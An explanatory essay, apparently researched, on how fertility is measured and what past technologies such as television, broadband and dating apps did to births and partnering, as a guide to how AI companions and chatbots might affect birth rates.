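# Could AI companions and automation lower human birth rates?

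## How birth rates are measured and what moves them

Birth rates have fallen in almost every rich country since about 2007. Economists and demographers have linked part of this fall, and some earlier changes in family size, to technologies and institutions such as television, home internet, smartphones and public pensions, which were not designed to affect births. Artificial intelligence could also affect births in two ways. AI companions, conversational systems that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, might take time or interest away from human partners. Automation, the use of machines for tasks that people did for pay or at home, might change how much young adults earn, how much free time they have and whether they expect to need their children's support in old age. Some of these changes would lower births and some would raise them.

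Judging any of this takes some care with measures, because the number in a headline about births can fall without anyone having fewer children.

### Yearly rates and lifetime totals

The general fertility rate (GFR) is the number of live births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. In the United States it stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007, then fell to 54 by 2024 (Myers and Hooper 2026, *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*). The GFR is easy to compute, but it depends on the ages of the women counted. When a large generation reaches its early forties, the GFR falls even if women of each age are having as many babies as before.

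The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. It is calculated by adding up the births per 1,000 women in each five-year age band and multiplying by five, since a woman spends five years in each band. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, give these provisional US rates for 2025: 0.1 at ages 10 to 14, then 11.7, 52.2, 85.6, 96.2, 55.1 and 12.8 for the bands up to age 44, and 1.1 for older mothers. These add up to 314.8, and multiplying by five gives 1,574 children per 1,000 women, or a TFR of 1.57. The Wall Street Journal arrived at the same figure in an article that To Vima carried.

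The TFR is a construct because it describes a hypothetical woman who experiences a single year's birth rates throughout her childbearing years. Completed fertility is the average number of children that actual women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It can't be known until those years are over, so Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025) stops with women born in 1974.

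Both measures are compared with replacement level, the number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the last, leaving migration aside. In rich countries it is about 2.1 rather than 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before adulthood.

The TFR and completed fertility part ways when people change the age at which they have children. Imagine a country where every woman has exactly two children, at 25 and at 30. Women born in 1996 or later decide to have them one year later, at 26 and 31. Here is what the statistics office would record, in births per woman at each age:

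| Year | Age 25 | Age 26 | Age 30 | Age 31 | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

In 2021 no first children are born, because the 25-year-olds are waiting and the 26-year-olds have already had theirs. This halves the year's births. The same happens in 2026 with second children. Completed fertility stays at 2.0 throughout. A fall in yearly birth rates that comes from people having children later, rather than having fewer, is called the postponement effect.

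Real postponement is slower and lasts longer. As a rule of thumb, if the average age of mothers rises by *r* years every year, the TFR is about (1 − *r*) times the number of children women will eventually have. If that age rises by a tenth of a year each year, the TFR stays at about 1.8 in a country where women still have two children each. Women in many European countries have been putting off births for several decades, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

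When births fall, nobody can tell at the time which ones are delayed and which will never happen. Some couples who put off having children later separate, change their minds or find that they can no longer conceive. Statisticians publish adjusted rates that try to remove the effect of timing (the version in OECD's *Fertility rates* works separately on first births, second births and so on), but demographers disagree about how far to trust them. The better method is to follow people for long enough to see how many children they have. *Educational Expansions and Fertility*, a study of college reforms in Norway, checked whether people had become parents by ages 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, and how many children they had at 40. If a reform lowered births at the younger ages but made no difference at 40, the reform only delayed births. Few studies of technology can follow people that long.

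### From meeting to birth

Most births follow the same sequence of steps. Two people meet, enter a lasting cohabiting or married partnership (demographers call this union formation), have sex with or without contraception, and conceive, and the pregnancy continues to term.

In the late 1970s the demographer John Bongaarts turned the later links into a formula, which Bongaarts (2015) revised in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*. The original version reads:

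TFR = C<sub>m</sub> × C<sub>c</sub> × C<sub>i</sub> × C<sub>a</sub> × TF

TF is total fecundity, the average number of children women would have if nothing limited births, typically around 15. Each C is the fraction of births, from 0 to 1, that remains after one restraint. C<sub>m</sub>, for marriage and cohabitation, equals 1 if all women live in a union and 0 if none do. C<sub>c</sub> is for contraception, C<sub>a</sub> for abortion, and C<sub>i</sub> for the months after a birth when breastfeeding or abstinence prevents another pregnancy.

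With invented values of 0.60 for unions, 0.25 for contraception and 0.90 for each of the other two indices, the TFR is 1.82. If the union index falls by a tenth, to 0.54, the TFR also falls by a tenth, to 1.64. Because the indices are multiplied together, a given percentage fall in any one of them lowers the TFR by the same percentage, provided the others stay the same. Often they don't, because couples who form later, for example, may compensate by having their children closer together.

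Bongaarts calls these factors proximate determinants, because fertility has to change when one of them changes and the rest stay the same. Income, education, television and chatbots are background determinants, which can affect births only by changing a proximate one. Anyone who blames a technology for falling births therefore needs to explain which proximate determinant it changes. A technology that keeps people from meeting would change the union index, while one that makes people want fewer children would act mostly through contraception and abortion.

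Two of the formula's simplifications matter for rich countries today. First, the formula assumes that only women in unions have children. Bongaarts's revision replaces the marriage index with one for sexual exposure, which also counts unmarried women who are pregnant, have recently given birth, had sex in the past month or use contraception. Second, the formula has no term for infertility. Bongaarts left it out because it varied little across the developing countries he studied, where only about 2 percent of women in their forties were childless. Leaving it out is less safe where many women first try for a child in their mid-thirties. In *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used US survey data and found a rise in medical difficulty having children. They also found a steep drop in the desire for children, but only among Gen Z, the youngest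 generation in the data.

### Where fertility stands

The world's total fertility rate (TFR) was 2.20 in 2023, according to the World Bank. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), who use the World Bank series in *Wide and Shallow*, expect it to fall below replacement before 2030. Other researchers think it already has. They disagree partly about the number of births, because many poor countries do not register them all and statisticians have to estimate the rest, and partly about the replacement rate. The usual figure of 2.1 applies to countries where nearly every child survives. Replacement for the world as a whole is somewhat higher, so a TFR of 2.20 could be above or below it.

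The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Its median member had a TFR of 1.71 in 2007 but only 1.44 by 2023, when every member except Israel was below 2.1.

In the United States, the general fertility rate (GFR) was 53.1 in 2025, down 1 percent in a year and 23 percent since 2007. The usual economic explanations do not readily explain this decline, which is concentrated among younger women. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports a one-year fall of 6 percent among women aged 20 to 24 and a small rise among women over 30. This pattern is consistent with women postponing births and with fewer women ever having children, and the yearly figures alone are not enough to distinguish between the two.

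Small changes in these rates can be misleading. The US National Center for Health Statistics first announced that the GFR had risen by 1 percent in 2024. A few months later, its *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025) reported that the rate had fallen by 1 percent. Births had risen by 1 percent, but the rate fell because new population estimates included more women.

South Korea's TFR is the lowest of any large country, but it has risen recently. It went from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, when births rose by 6.7 percent to 254,300, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Births may keep rising, since marriages, which tend to lead births by one to two years, rose by 8.1 percent in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* (2026).

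Korean mothers are also still getting older. Between 2020 and 2025, the birth rate at ages 25 to 29 fell from 30.6 to 21.2 per 1,000 women, while the rate at 35 to 39 rose from 42.3 to 52.1. The average age at birth reached 33.8 in 2025, up 0.2 years from 2024. By the rule of thumb above, a TFR of 0.80 then corresponds to about 1.0 child over a lifetime, which is still less than half of replacement. This estimate is crude because the average age also rises when young women give up on having children altogether.

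China publishes a count of births every year but a total fertility rate only occasionally. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put that rate at roughly one child per woman.

### Fewer couples, or fewer children per couple

An AI companion that stands in for a partner would affect whether people meet and form couples, which are early steps toward having children. How much that could matter depends on which steps account for the recent decline in birth rates, and evidence from two countries points in opposite directions.

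Hudson and Moscoso Boedo studied U.S. adults aged 25 to 44 between 2003 and 2024. The married share fell from 64 to 54 percent, and the average number of children in the household among married adults fell from 1.66 to 1.55. They calculate that 70 percent of the decline in children per adult came from fewer people being married and 30 percent from smaller families among the married.

The 70 figure may be only a rough estimate. In the same data, the share with no partner rose by only six points, from 29 to 35 percent. The other four points of the fall in marriage appear to be people living together without marrying, but the calculation treats them as if they had left the pool of couples. The calculation also counts children living in the household, which reflects births from up to 18 years earlier and misses children who live with their other parent.

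Finland has much better records, with population registers that track who lives with whom, whether or not they are married. In *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?*, Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2022) used these registers to compute the yearly chances, at each age, of moving between being single, cohabiting, married and a first-time parent. If those chances had stayed at their 2010 levels, 78.6 percent of women would eventually have had a child, compared with 68.1 percent at 2018 levels.

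Lower chances of having a first child explain 76 percent of that drop. Less union formation explains 21 percent, nearly all of it because fewer couples who already live together are marrying. The fall in couples moving in together accounts for just 2 percent. More break-ups add 6 percent. These shares overlap, so they do not sum to 100. Hellstrand and colleagues summarise this as three quarters of the decline happening within unions. This slightly overstates the share, because the 76 percent includes 17 points from women who were single one year and had both a partner and a baby the next, and 4 points from single mothers. Women who were already in a couple account for the other 55 points.

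Part of the gap between the two countries comes from differences in method. The US calculation counts only marriage as a union and includes all children in the home, while the Finnish one also counts cohabitation and includes only first births. I doubt these differences explain the whole gap.

The number of new couples in Finland hardly changed, but they had far fewer first children. Hellstrand and colleagues point out that this may have caused some of the fall in marriage, because couples who do not want a child have less reason to marry.

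The Finnish average doesn't show how much harder pairing up became for 25-year-olds with only basic schooling. Between 2010 and 2018, the yearly chance of moving in with a partner fell by 45 percent for men in this group and 27 percent for women.

If births in a country fell by 20 percent, fewer marriages would account for 14 of those percentage points on the US split, and changes in unions would account for about 5 on the Finnish split. A substitute for partners could explain only some of that portion, because people also stay single for other reasons, and it would not explain why existing couples have no children or stop at one. These splits describe the past, so they don't limit the effect of a future technology that cut union formation far more sharply. AI companions could also lower births among couples, for example by reducing how often they have sex, but that is a separate claim that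 needs its own evidence.

### How researchers isolate a cause

Births fell as smartphones spread, but many other things changed at the same time. To test whether a technology affects births, economists look for places or people that got it for reasons unrelated to births.

In an invented example, a cable company brings a new entertainment service to the northern towns of a country in 2010 but not to the south. By 2014 the GFR has fallen from 60 to 54 in the north and from 62 to 59 in the south. A difference-in-differences study compares the fall of 6 in the north with the fall of 3 in the south, so the estimated effect of the service is a fall of 3 births per 1,000 women. This estimate is correct only if the GFR in the north would also have fallen by 3 without the service. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the GFR moved in parallel in the two regions before 2010.

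The comparison would be misleading if the company chose the north because young professionals, who have children late, were moving there. Researchers can address this problem with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes exposure to the technology and, by assumption, affects births in no other way. Terrain might work, since cable costs more to lay in hilly areas. Suppose 70 percent of households subscribe in flat towns and 30 percent in hilly ones, and births fell by 2 per 1,000 more in the flat towns. Dividing 2 by the 40-point gap in subscriptions (0.4) gives an estimated decline of 5 per 1,000 for going from no subscribers to everyone subscribing. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use rugged terrain this way to study mobile and home internet. But the assumption may not hold, because hilly towns may also have fewer jobs and lose young people, which would affect births regardless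 of cable.

Researchers use placebo tests to check for an effect where there should be none. They could treat 2006 as the launch year and rerun the comparison on the years before the real launch, or study towns wired by a rival company that did not offer the service. If births still appear to respond, something other than the service is producing the apparent effect. Myers and Hooper run both kinds of test for the iPhone. Finding no effect in these tests rules out many rival explanations, but not another change that reached the same towns in the same year as the technology.

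## Television: small families on screen and evenings spent watching

Television could lower births in two ways. Viewers may imitate the lives they see on screen, and so want fewer children if the families shown are small. Watching also takes up time, mostly in the evening, that people might otherwise spend with a partner or looking for one. This displacement of time or contact with other people could lead them to have sex less often and make them less likely to form couples.

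If television affected births because viewers copied the families on screen, what chatbots tell people about family life could affect births too. If television mattered because of the hours it took up, the content of chatbot conversations would hardly matter.

### Globo's arrival in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for part of that time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television set rose from 8 to 81 percent. Rede Globo, the dominant network, began broadcasting in 1965 and made almost all of the country's soap operas, or novelas.

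The families in these novelas were very small. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) coded the plots of 115 novelas aired between 1965 and 1999. Among lead female characters under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. This may be partly because a plot that follows four or five families would have too many characters if the families were large.

Globo reached different parts of Brazil at different times. Of the study's 3,659 areas, 4 had the signal in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. The researchers could therefore use a difference-in-differences comparison between areas that had gained the signal and areas that did not yet have it.

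In the raw census data, women in areas with Globo had 0.30 fewer children than women elsewhere. About nine tenths of this gap arose because Globo reached the more developed areas first, and women there already had smaller families. Comparing changes within the same area reduces the gap to 0.03 children, compared with an average of 2.7 per woman.

This smaller figure is hard to interpret because it counts all the children a woman has ever had, including those born before the signal arrived. So La Ferrara and colleagues also used the ages of children living at home in the 1991 census to reconstruct births year by year. In any given year, a woman whose area had Globo was 0.55 percentage points less likely to give birth. That is a fall of about 6 percent relative to the average chance of 9.4 percent, roughly the same as the fall associated with two more years of schooling in the same data.

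If a woman's chance of giving birth is half a percentage point lower in each of the 35 years from age 15 to 49, she has about 0.19 fewer children on average. Brazil's TFR fell by 2.9 between 1970 and 1991, so the arrival of Globo would explain roughly 7 percent of the decline. That is a large effect for a television network, but it leaves most of the decline to other causes.

The effect also varied with age:

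| Age | Average chance of a birth in a year | Change with Globo, in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 9.9% | −0.24 (not statistically significant) | −2% |
| 25–34 | 13.5% | −0.93 | −7% |
| 35–44 | 5.7% | −0.73 | −13% |

The largest relative fall in births came after 35, when women had little time left to catch up. If women had been postponing births, the fall would have come at younger ages, with some recovery later. This suggests that they were stopping earlier, after fewer children, and that Globo lowered completed fertility, not just the yearly birth rate. Census data show the same pattern nationwide. Women aged 30 to 34 had borne an average of 4.4 children in 1970 and 3.2 in 1991, while the average for women under 25 did not change.

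The poorest and least educated women responded most. The effect shrank with each additional year of a woman's schooling, and the estimates imply that it disappears at about seven and a half years. A plausible reason is that better-educated women already knew about other ways of living from reading or from people they met.

### What could still be wrong with the Brazilian result

Without Globo, births would probably have moved in parallel in areas that got the signal early and areas that got it late. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious connection to local birth rates. Births also did not start to fall until the signal arrived.

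La Ferrara and colleagues ran a placebo test, checking whether areas that would get Globo only by the next census already had fewer children. The estimate was almost exactly zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one they attribute to Globo, so the test is less reassuring than the estimate alone suggests.

Television may also have arrived alongside other changes, such as better roads, shops selling consumer goods or easier access to contraception. The researchers adjusted for household wealth, schooling and the number of doctors and nurses, among other factors, but census data don't cover everything that changes when a remote town joins the national economy.

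Econometricians have since found another problem with the standard calculation. When places get a technology at different times, it partly uses places that already have the technology as the comparison group, which can distort the result if the effect grows over time. In Brazil the effect appeared at once and then stayed about the same size, so the distortion is probably small. The journal version by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) also kept the main conclusions.

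### Copying characters or just watching television?

Even if Globo did lower births, it could have done so by keeping couples in front of the set rather than by showing them small families. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations in several ways.

One comparison covered the 20 most common first names among children born around 1994 in each of 366 areas and the names of the main characters in that year's novelas. At least one name matched in 33 percent of the areas with Globo and 8.5 percent of those without it. Parents were clearly paying attention to the characters and copying from them, but choosing a baby's name is a much smaller decision than choosing not to have another child.

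La Ferrara and colleagues also looked at SBT, a rival network that started in 1980 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. If watching television lowered births only by taking up the evening, SBT should have lowered them too, but they found no significant effect. This result is inconclusive because, in areas that had SBT but not Globo, the estimated fall was 0.4 percentage points a year, close to Globo's 0.55, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or Globo's effect.

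The variation in the plots is more convincing evidence. Globo's effect was about twice as large in years after a novela whose heroine had risen in society. It was also larger for women close in age to a heroine. Having Globo lowered the chance of a birth by 0.45 percentage points, and by a further 0.3 if a lead character in the previous year had been within four years of the woman's age. A general trend towards smaller families would not produce this pattern, because the heroines' ages went up and down from year to year. Imitation seems a more natural explanation than displacement. Displacement could produce the pattern only if women watched more when the heroine was about their age, though they may well have done so.

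### Cable television in Indian villages

Imitation also appears in research on rural India, where cable television brought villagers programmes about urban life. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, used surveys of the same households in 180 villages and neighbourhoods in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of these places during that period. Women there became less likely to find wife-beating acceptable or to prefer sons, they had more say in household decisions, and fertility fell.

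Jensen and Oster reported in an earlier version of their paper that fertility fell mainly because gaps between births grew longer. This result is weaker than the Brazilian one, because a longer gap may mean only that the next child comes later. Three years of data are too few to show how many children these women eventually had.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and could reproduce most of the results. Their main worry was that only 21 villages gained cable, so the survey had little chance of detecting effects of a realistic size, on fertility or anything else. In a survey like that, an estimate tends to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it, so a significant result is less trustworthy than usual. They were also troubled that attitudes changed within a year of cable arriving, because such a fast change makes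 it more likely that something else was changing in those villages at the same time.

They also found that cable made essentially no difference to the attitudes or autonomy of women with no schooling, who were 54 percent of the sample. In Brazil, the least educated women had responded most. Different programmes or different barriers to acting on what women saw might explain the contrast. It is risky to apply a pattern from one country's television audience to another's, let alone to people using chatbots.

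### MTV's *16 and Pregnant*

In the United States, the best-known claim concerns *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that made early parenthood look hard. The series began in June 2009 and followed teenage girls through pregnancy and the first months of motherhood.

Girls who chose to watch MTV's *16 and Pregnant* probably differed from girls who didn't, so Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, compared television markets instead of viewers and non-viewers. They used MTV's ratings from before the series began as an instrumental variable, reasoning that more teenagers would see it where the channel was already popular. They estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent in its first year and a half, which was 24 percent of the total decline in that period.

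The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reproduced every result but rejected the conclusion. They objected mainly that birth trends already differed between markets before 2009. Where MTV was popular, births to Black teenagers had been falling more slowly than elsewhere, and births to Hispanic teenagers had been falling faster. The programme also started during a severe recession, which may have affected these groups differently. When they allowed for such differences, the programme's estimated effect shrank.

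Kearney and Levine (2018), in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, replied that the earlier trends were parallel among white teenagers, who accounted for much of the effect. The critics could make that result statistically insignificant too, but only by giving each television market its own trend, which leaves little variation to analyze over just six years. That is a fair point, but it also shows how little information the data contain.

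Placebo tests make the original estimate harder to defend. The critics reran the analysis with imaginary, earlier launch dates. Kearney and Levine argue that these tests should allow for curved trends in each market, and they reprint 18 of the critics' estimates that do. With an imaginary launch in spring 2004, the analysis found a larger fall in births than it did with the real launch in 2009. With one in late 2005, it found a rise that was larger still. Both results were statistically significant, although there was no programme to cause either. We therefore can't learn much about an effect of 4 percent from this method.

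Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, used the dispute to argue more generally that parallel trends before a programme starts do not guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without it. They say researchers should first explain why birth rates differed between the places being compared, and why the same cause would not also make the rates change at different speeds.

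Kearney and Levine had also linked the series to online searches and tweets about birth control and abortion. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found that this link disappeared or turned negative when they included periods without new episodes.

The association between MTV's popularity and a faster fall in teenage births after 2009 still holds. The series may have contributed to that fall, but the figure of 4.3 percent is not a reliable measure of television's effect. Even a correct estimate would be weak evidence about family size, since a girl who avoids a birth at 17 may have the same number of children in the end.

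### Evenings in front of the set

There is less evidence on whether watching television takes time away from sex. In *Does Television Kill Your Sex Life?* (2018), Adrienne Lucas and Nicholas Wilson combined household surveys of nearly four million people in 80 countries. By their most cautious estimate, people who owned a television were about 6 percent less likely to have had sex in the past week.

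This is only a correlation. Lucas and Wilson adjusted for household wealth, but families who buy a television may still differ from those who don't in working hours, sleeping arrangements or health. They also did not use a staggered rollout, such as Globo's arrival in some Brazilian towns years before others.

Even if television did cause the whole difference, births would fall by much less than 6 percent. A couple who use no contraception and have a 20 percent chance of conceiving each month will wait an average of 5 months to conceive. If their monthly chance falls by 6 percent, to 18.8 percent, the average wait rises to 5.3 months. Including pregnancy and the infertile months after a birth, the interval between children might rise from 30 months to 30.3, so births would fall by about 1 percent. The effect would be smaller still for couples who use reliable contraception until they want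 a child.

The Brazilian results don't fit displacement well either. If couples were watching television instead of having sex, births should also have fallen among young women, who conceive most easily, but there was no clear fall before age 25.

This evidence mainly concerns people who already have partners. Television could also have kept single people at home, but none of these studies measures that directly. Smartphones and AI companions might affect single people differently from a family television, which tends to bring people into the same room.

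### From soap operas to chatbots

AI systems also convey norms about family life. People ask chatbots whether they are ready for a baby, can afford a second one or should stay with a partner who doesn't want children. The answers inevitably present some choices as normal, sensible or risky. Because a handful of companies make the most popular chatbots, a slight tendency in one model's answers could reach millions of people, as Globo's heroines did.

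Chatbots would probably have a smaller effect than television had in Brazil. When Globo began to spread, its heroines typically had no children, while women in the audience were having five or six. In a country where the TFR is already 1.5, a chatbot would have to depart a long way from current practice to offer a comparable contrast. The Brazilian effect also faded out at seven or eight years of schooling, and most adults in rich countries have had more than that. Finally, a novela showed everyone the same family, which neighbours could then discuss, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on what the user asks and believes, and may often reinforce an existing preference.

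Unlike a soap opera, though, a conversation can address a person's own doubts. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A short exchange lowered their belief by about 20 percent on average, and the change was still there two months later. The number of children people want, however, is not a factual belief that an argument can refute, and acting on it takes years and usually a partner's agreement.

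The effect could also go in either direction. A chatbot that emphasises the costs and risks of parenthood might discourage people from having children, while one that calms exaggerated fears, or helps a couple plan a budget and childcare, might encourage them. The television studies offer little guidance on this, since they examined programmes that showed small families or made early motherhood look hard. None tested whether appealing portrayals of larger families raise births.

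There is little research on what chatbots say about having children, and no study appears to have measured whether talking to one changes how many children people intend to have or actually have. Researchers could test the effect on intentions fairly easily by randomly assigning people to discuss either family plans or an unrelated subject with a chatbot, then asking them immediately and a year later how many children they want. Testing the effect on births would be much harder because, at current US birth rates, a trial would need roughly 80,000 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting, within one year, a fall as large as the 6 percent in Brazil.

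## Home internet and dating apps: information and partner search

Home internet could affect births in more ways than television, because people also use it to look things up, work and find partners. Economists have linked its spread to more births among German women over 25, fewer births among American teenagers and more marriages among Americans in their twenties. None of these results is firmly established, but it makes sense that they differ, since the three groups had different uses for a fast connection.

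### More second children in Germany

Nearly all German households with broadband in the 2000s had DSL, which runs over ordinary telephone lines. A DSL connection became much more expensive beyond about 4,200 metres of wire from the local exchange. The telephone company had chosen its exchange sites long before DSL existed, so two similar households could have very different access. Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2017), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, used this distance as an instrumental variable, together with a telephone technology incompatible with DSL that parts of East Germany had adopted after reunification. Their data covered 17,467 people aged 17 to 45 between 2008 and 2012.

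Among women aged 25 to 45 with at least an intermediate school qualification, DSL raised the chance of a birth in a given year by 12 percentage points. The effect came from second and later children, with no clear effect on first births. DSL also had no clear effect for men, women under 25 or women with less schooling. Billari and colleagues call the women who were affected "high-educated", but this group excludes only the least educated and accounts for 73 percent of the observations on women aged 25 to 45.

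The suspected reason is that DSL let mothers do part of their jobs at home, so they gave up less of their earnings to have another child. This lowers the opportunity cost of a child (the earnings and other uses of time that parents give up to raise one). DSL raised the share of these women who did some work at home by 30 percentage points, though this estimate is very imprecise. Dial-up, which was fast enough for looking things up but not for remote work, was not linked to births. DSL was also associated with shorter working hours and more time spent on childcare, but a woman who has just had a baby will work less and do more childcare whatever her internet connection.

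The estimate's main weakness is its size. These women had a 7.2 percent chance of giving birth in an average year, and about 82 percent of the whole sample had DSL. If DSL had added 12 points to every subscriber's chance, it would account for 0.82 × 12 = 9.8 points, more than the total, and women without DSL would need a negative chance of giving birth. So the estimate can only apply to the minority of households whose decision to subscribe depended on distance, and even for them the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 24 points. A simple comparison of women with and without DSL, adjusted for income and other differences, gives a difference of half a point, which is not statistically significant.

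The effect did not shrink in the final version of the study. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, a summary by Billari, Giuntella and Stella, gives it as 13.3 points. Their 2019 paper, *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, reports that county-level data on total fertility confirm the result. The direction of the effect is more credible than its estimated size.

### Fewer teenage births in the United States

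Guldi and Herbst (2017), in *Offline effects of online connecting*, compared US counties that broadband providers reached at different times between 1999 and 2007. They estimate that going from no coverage to full coverage lowered births by 2.2 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19.

Average coverage rose by only 23 percentage points over those years, so broadband would explain a fall of about 0.5 births per 1,000, or about 10 percent of the actual fall of 4.9 (from 51.8 to 46.8). Guldi and Herbst estimate "at least 7 %", but they divide by the initial level of broadband coverage when they should divide by the initial birth rate.

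The measure of coverage is crude because it counts a postcode as covered if a single household or business there had broadband. By that standard, coverage was 76 percent in 1999, yet only 3 percent of adults had broadband at home in 2000. The effect is also not statistically significant when the analysis uses percentage changes in the birth rate instead of births per 1,000.

Teenagers with broadband may have learned more about contraception, or they may have spent evenings online that they would otherwise have spent together. Gonorrhoea rates could not distinguish between these explanations, because less sex and more condom use would both lower them. The estimates were also too imprecise to show whether the rates fell. Abortion rates did not clearly change.

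Chatbots could have either effect on today's teenagers, but there are far fewer teenage births left to prevent. At 2025 rates, ending all teenage births would lower the US total fertility rate by only 0.06 births per woman.

### More marriages among people in their twenties

Broadband also gave single people a new way to meet. *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates* (Bellou, 2015) compares US states where home broadband spread quickly with those where it spread slowly, using marriage data from 1990 to 1995 and from 2001 to 2006. Each additional broadband line per 100 residents raised the share of white 21- to 30-year-olds who had ever married by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. The average state had 0.9 lines per 100 residents in 2000 and about 14 in 2005. Bellou calculates that marriage rates in this group were 13 to 33 percent higher than they would have been without broadband.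 Marriage was still becoming less common among young adults, but the decline was smaller where broadband spread faster.

One placebo test supports this reading. The spread of broadband after 2000 did not predict changes in marriage rates between 1985 and 1990. It might have done so if the states where broadband spread faster had always had different marriage trends. But the comparison is still between whole states, and broadband spread fastest in places like New Jersey and Connecticut, where people already married late and marriage rates among people in their twenties had less room to fall. Bellou controls for a linear trend in each state, but that doesn't capture a decline that is levelling off.

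The estimate also looks too large. If broadband raised marriage rates by 13 percent, about one marriage in nine would not otherwise have happened by that age. At 33 percent, it would be one in four. Yet only 11 percent of couples who met between 1999 and 2003 had met online, and 20 percent of those who met between 2004 and 2006. For the estimate to hold, nearly all the couples who met online would have to be people who would otherwise have stayed single. That is hard to reconcile with Bellou's own evidence that meeting online partly replaced introductions through friends and family.

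Some of the extra marriages may have been ones that would have happened later anyway. The share of Americans married by 30 had been falling for decades, but the share married by 40 had changed much less.

### Why more meetings need not mean more couples

Economists model the search for a partner much like the search for a job. A single person meets candidates one after another and settles down with the first who meets a minimum standard, which depends on what the person expects to find by continuing to look. If meeting people is slow and tiring, it makes sense to accept a reasonably good match. The standard rises as meeting people gets quicker and easier, because someone who turns down a candidate can find another with less effort.

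Suppose Anna meets 10 eligible people a year. She would settle down with one in five of them, and the same share would settle down with her. If these two judgements are unrelated, one meeting in 25 leads to a partnership. That gives her 0.4 partnerships a year, or an average wait of two and a half years.

Then everyone in town joins a dating app, and Anna meets 20 people a year. She and the people she meets become choosier, and each now accepts one in seven. One meeting in 49 therefore leads to a partnership, so she can expect 20 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.41 partnerships a year. Her average wait has barely changed, although she meets twice as many people and neither side has become much more selective. She may end up with someone who suits her better, which could make the relationship last longer.

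Meeting more candidates can make people choosier, but they still pair up faster if the candidates are all much alike, because they gain little by holding out. In a simple version of the model, where the quality of candidates is spread evenly between the worst and the best, doubling the number of meetings raises the rate of pairing by about 40 percent. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, people gain more by holding out, and the increase in pairing can disappear.

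Technology can also lower the rate of pairing. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) simulates the effects of easier search. In the simulations, looking for a partner becomes more attractive, but each searcher is less likely to find a match because people keep looking. The total number of couples can therefore rise or fall.

### What Tinder did at US colleges

By 2021, over 40 percent of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online, about four times the share in the early 2000s, according to *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026). This doesn't mean that more couples formed, since many of these people would otherwise have met someone at work or through friends.

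Tinder's founders recruited its first users by promoting it through fraternities and sororities, the student social clubs found at many American colleges. The app became popular in the summer of 2013, after it introduced swiping and became available on Android phones. To find out what dating apps changed, Büyükeren and colleagues compared club members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after that summer. They used about 1.1 million survey responses collected between 2008 and 2019.

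After Tinder's launch, club members had 0.22 more sexual partners a year relative to other students; the average for all students was 1.5. They also became 3.1 percentage points more likely to have had sex in the past year. But they were no more likely to be living with a partner, and they reported no fewer relationship problems. The matching model predicts roughly this pattern when people meet more candidates and keep looking.

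Students outside the clubs did become more likely to live with a partner at colleges where fraternities and sororities were prominent, and where Tinder use was therefore higher. Büyükeren and colleagues calculate that moving a college from the 25th percentile of Tinder use to the median raises the share of these students living with a partner by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 11 percent. This estimate is less reliable because it compares whole colleges, which may have been changing for other reasons. Still, the study does not prove that dating apps produce only casual sex. The app may have helped students outside the clubs more because club members already had plenty of parties at which to meet people.

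Neither result provides much evidence about births, because the students were 21 on average and most Americans have children considerably later. In a conference version of the study, Xiong, Makarin and Buyukeren (2023) also reported more unplanned pregnancies, but not how many led to births.

Ershov and colleagues studied marriages directly, using county-level data on dating-site and app use. Between 2017 and 2023, a 1 percent increase in mobile dating app use lowered marriages by 0.40 percent and divorces by 0.33 percent. For the older desktop sites, between 2002 and 2013, they found no average effect on marriages but an increase among younger users, which fits Bellou's result. They suggest that the effects differed because desktop sites gave users more information about potential partners. Desktop sites had long profiles (eHarmony's questionnaire had 258 questions), while apps made it very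 easy to browse photographs that reveal little about whether two people would get along.
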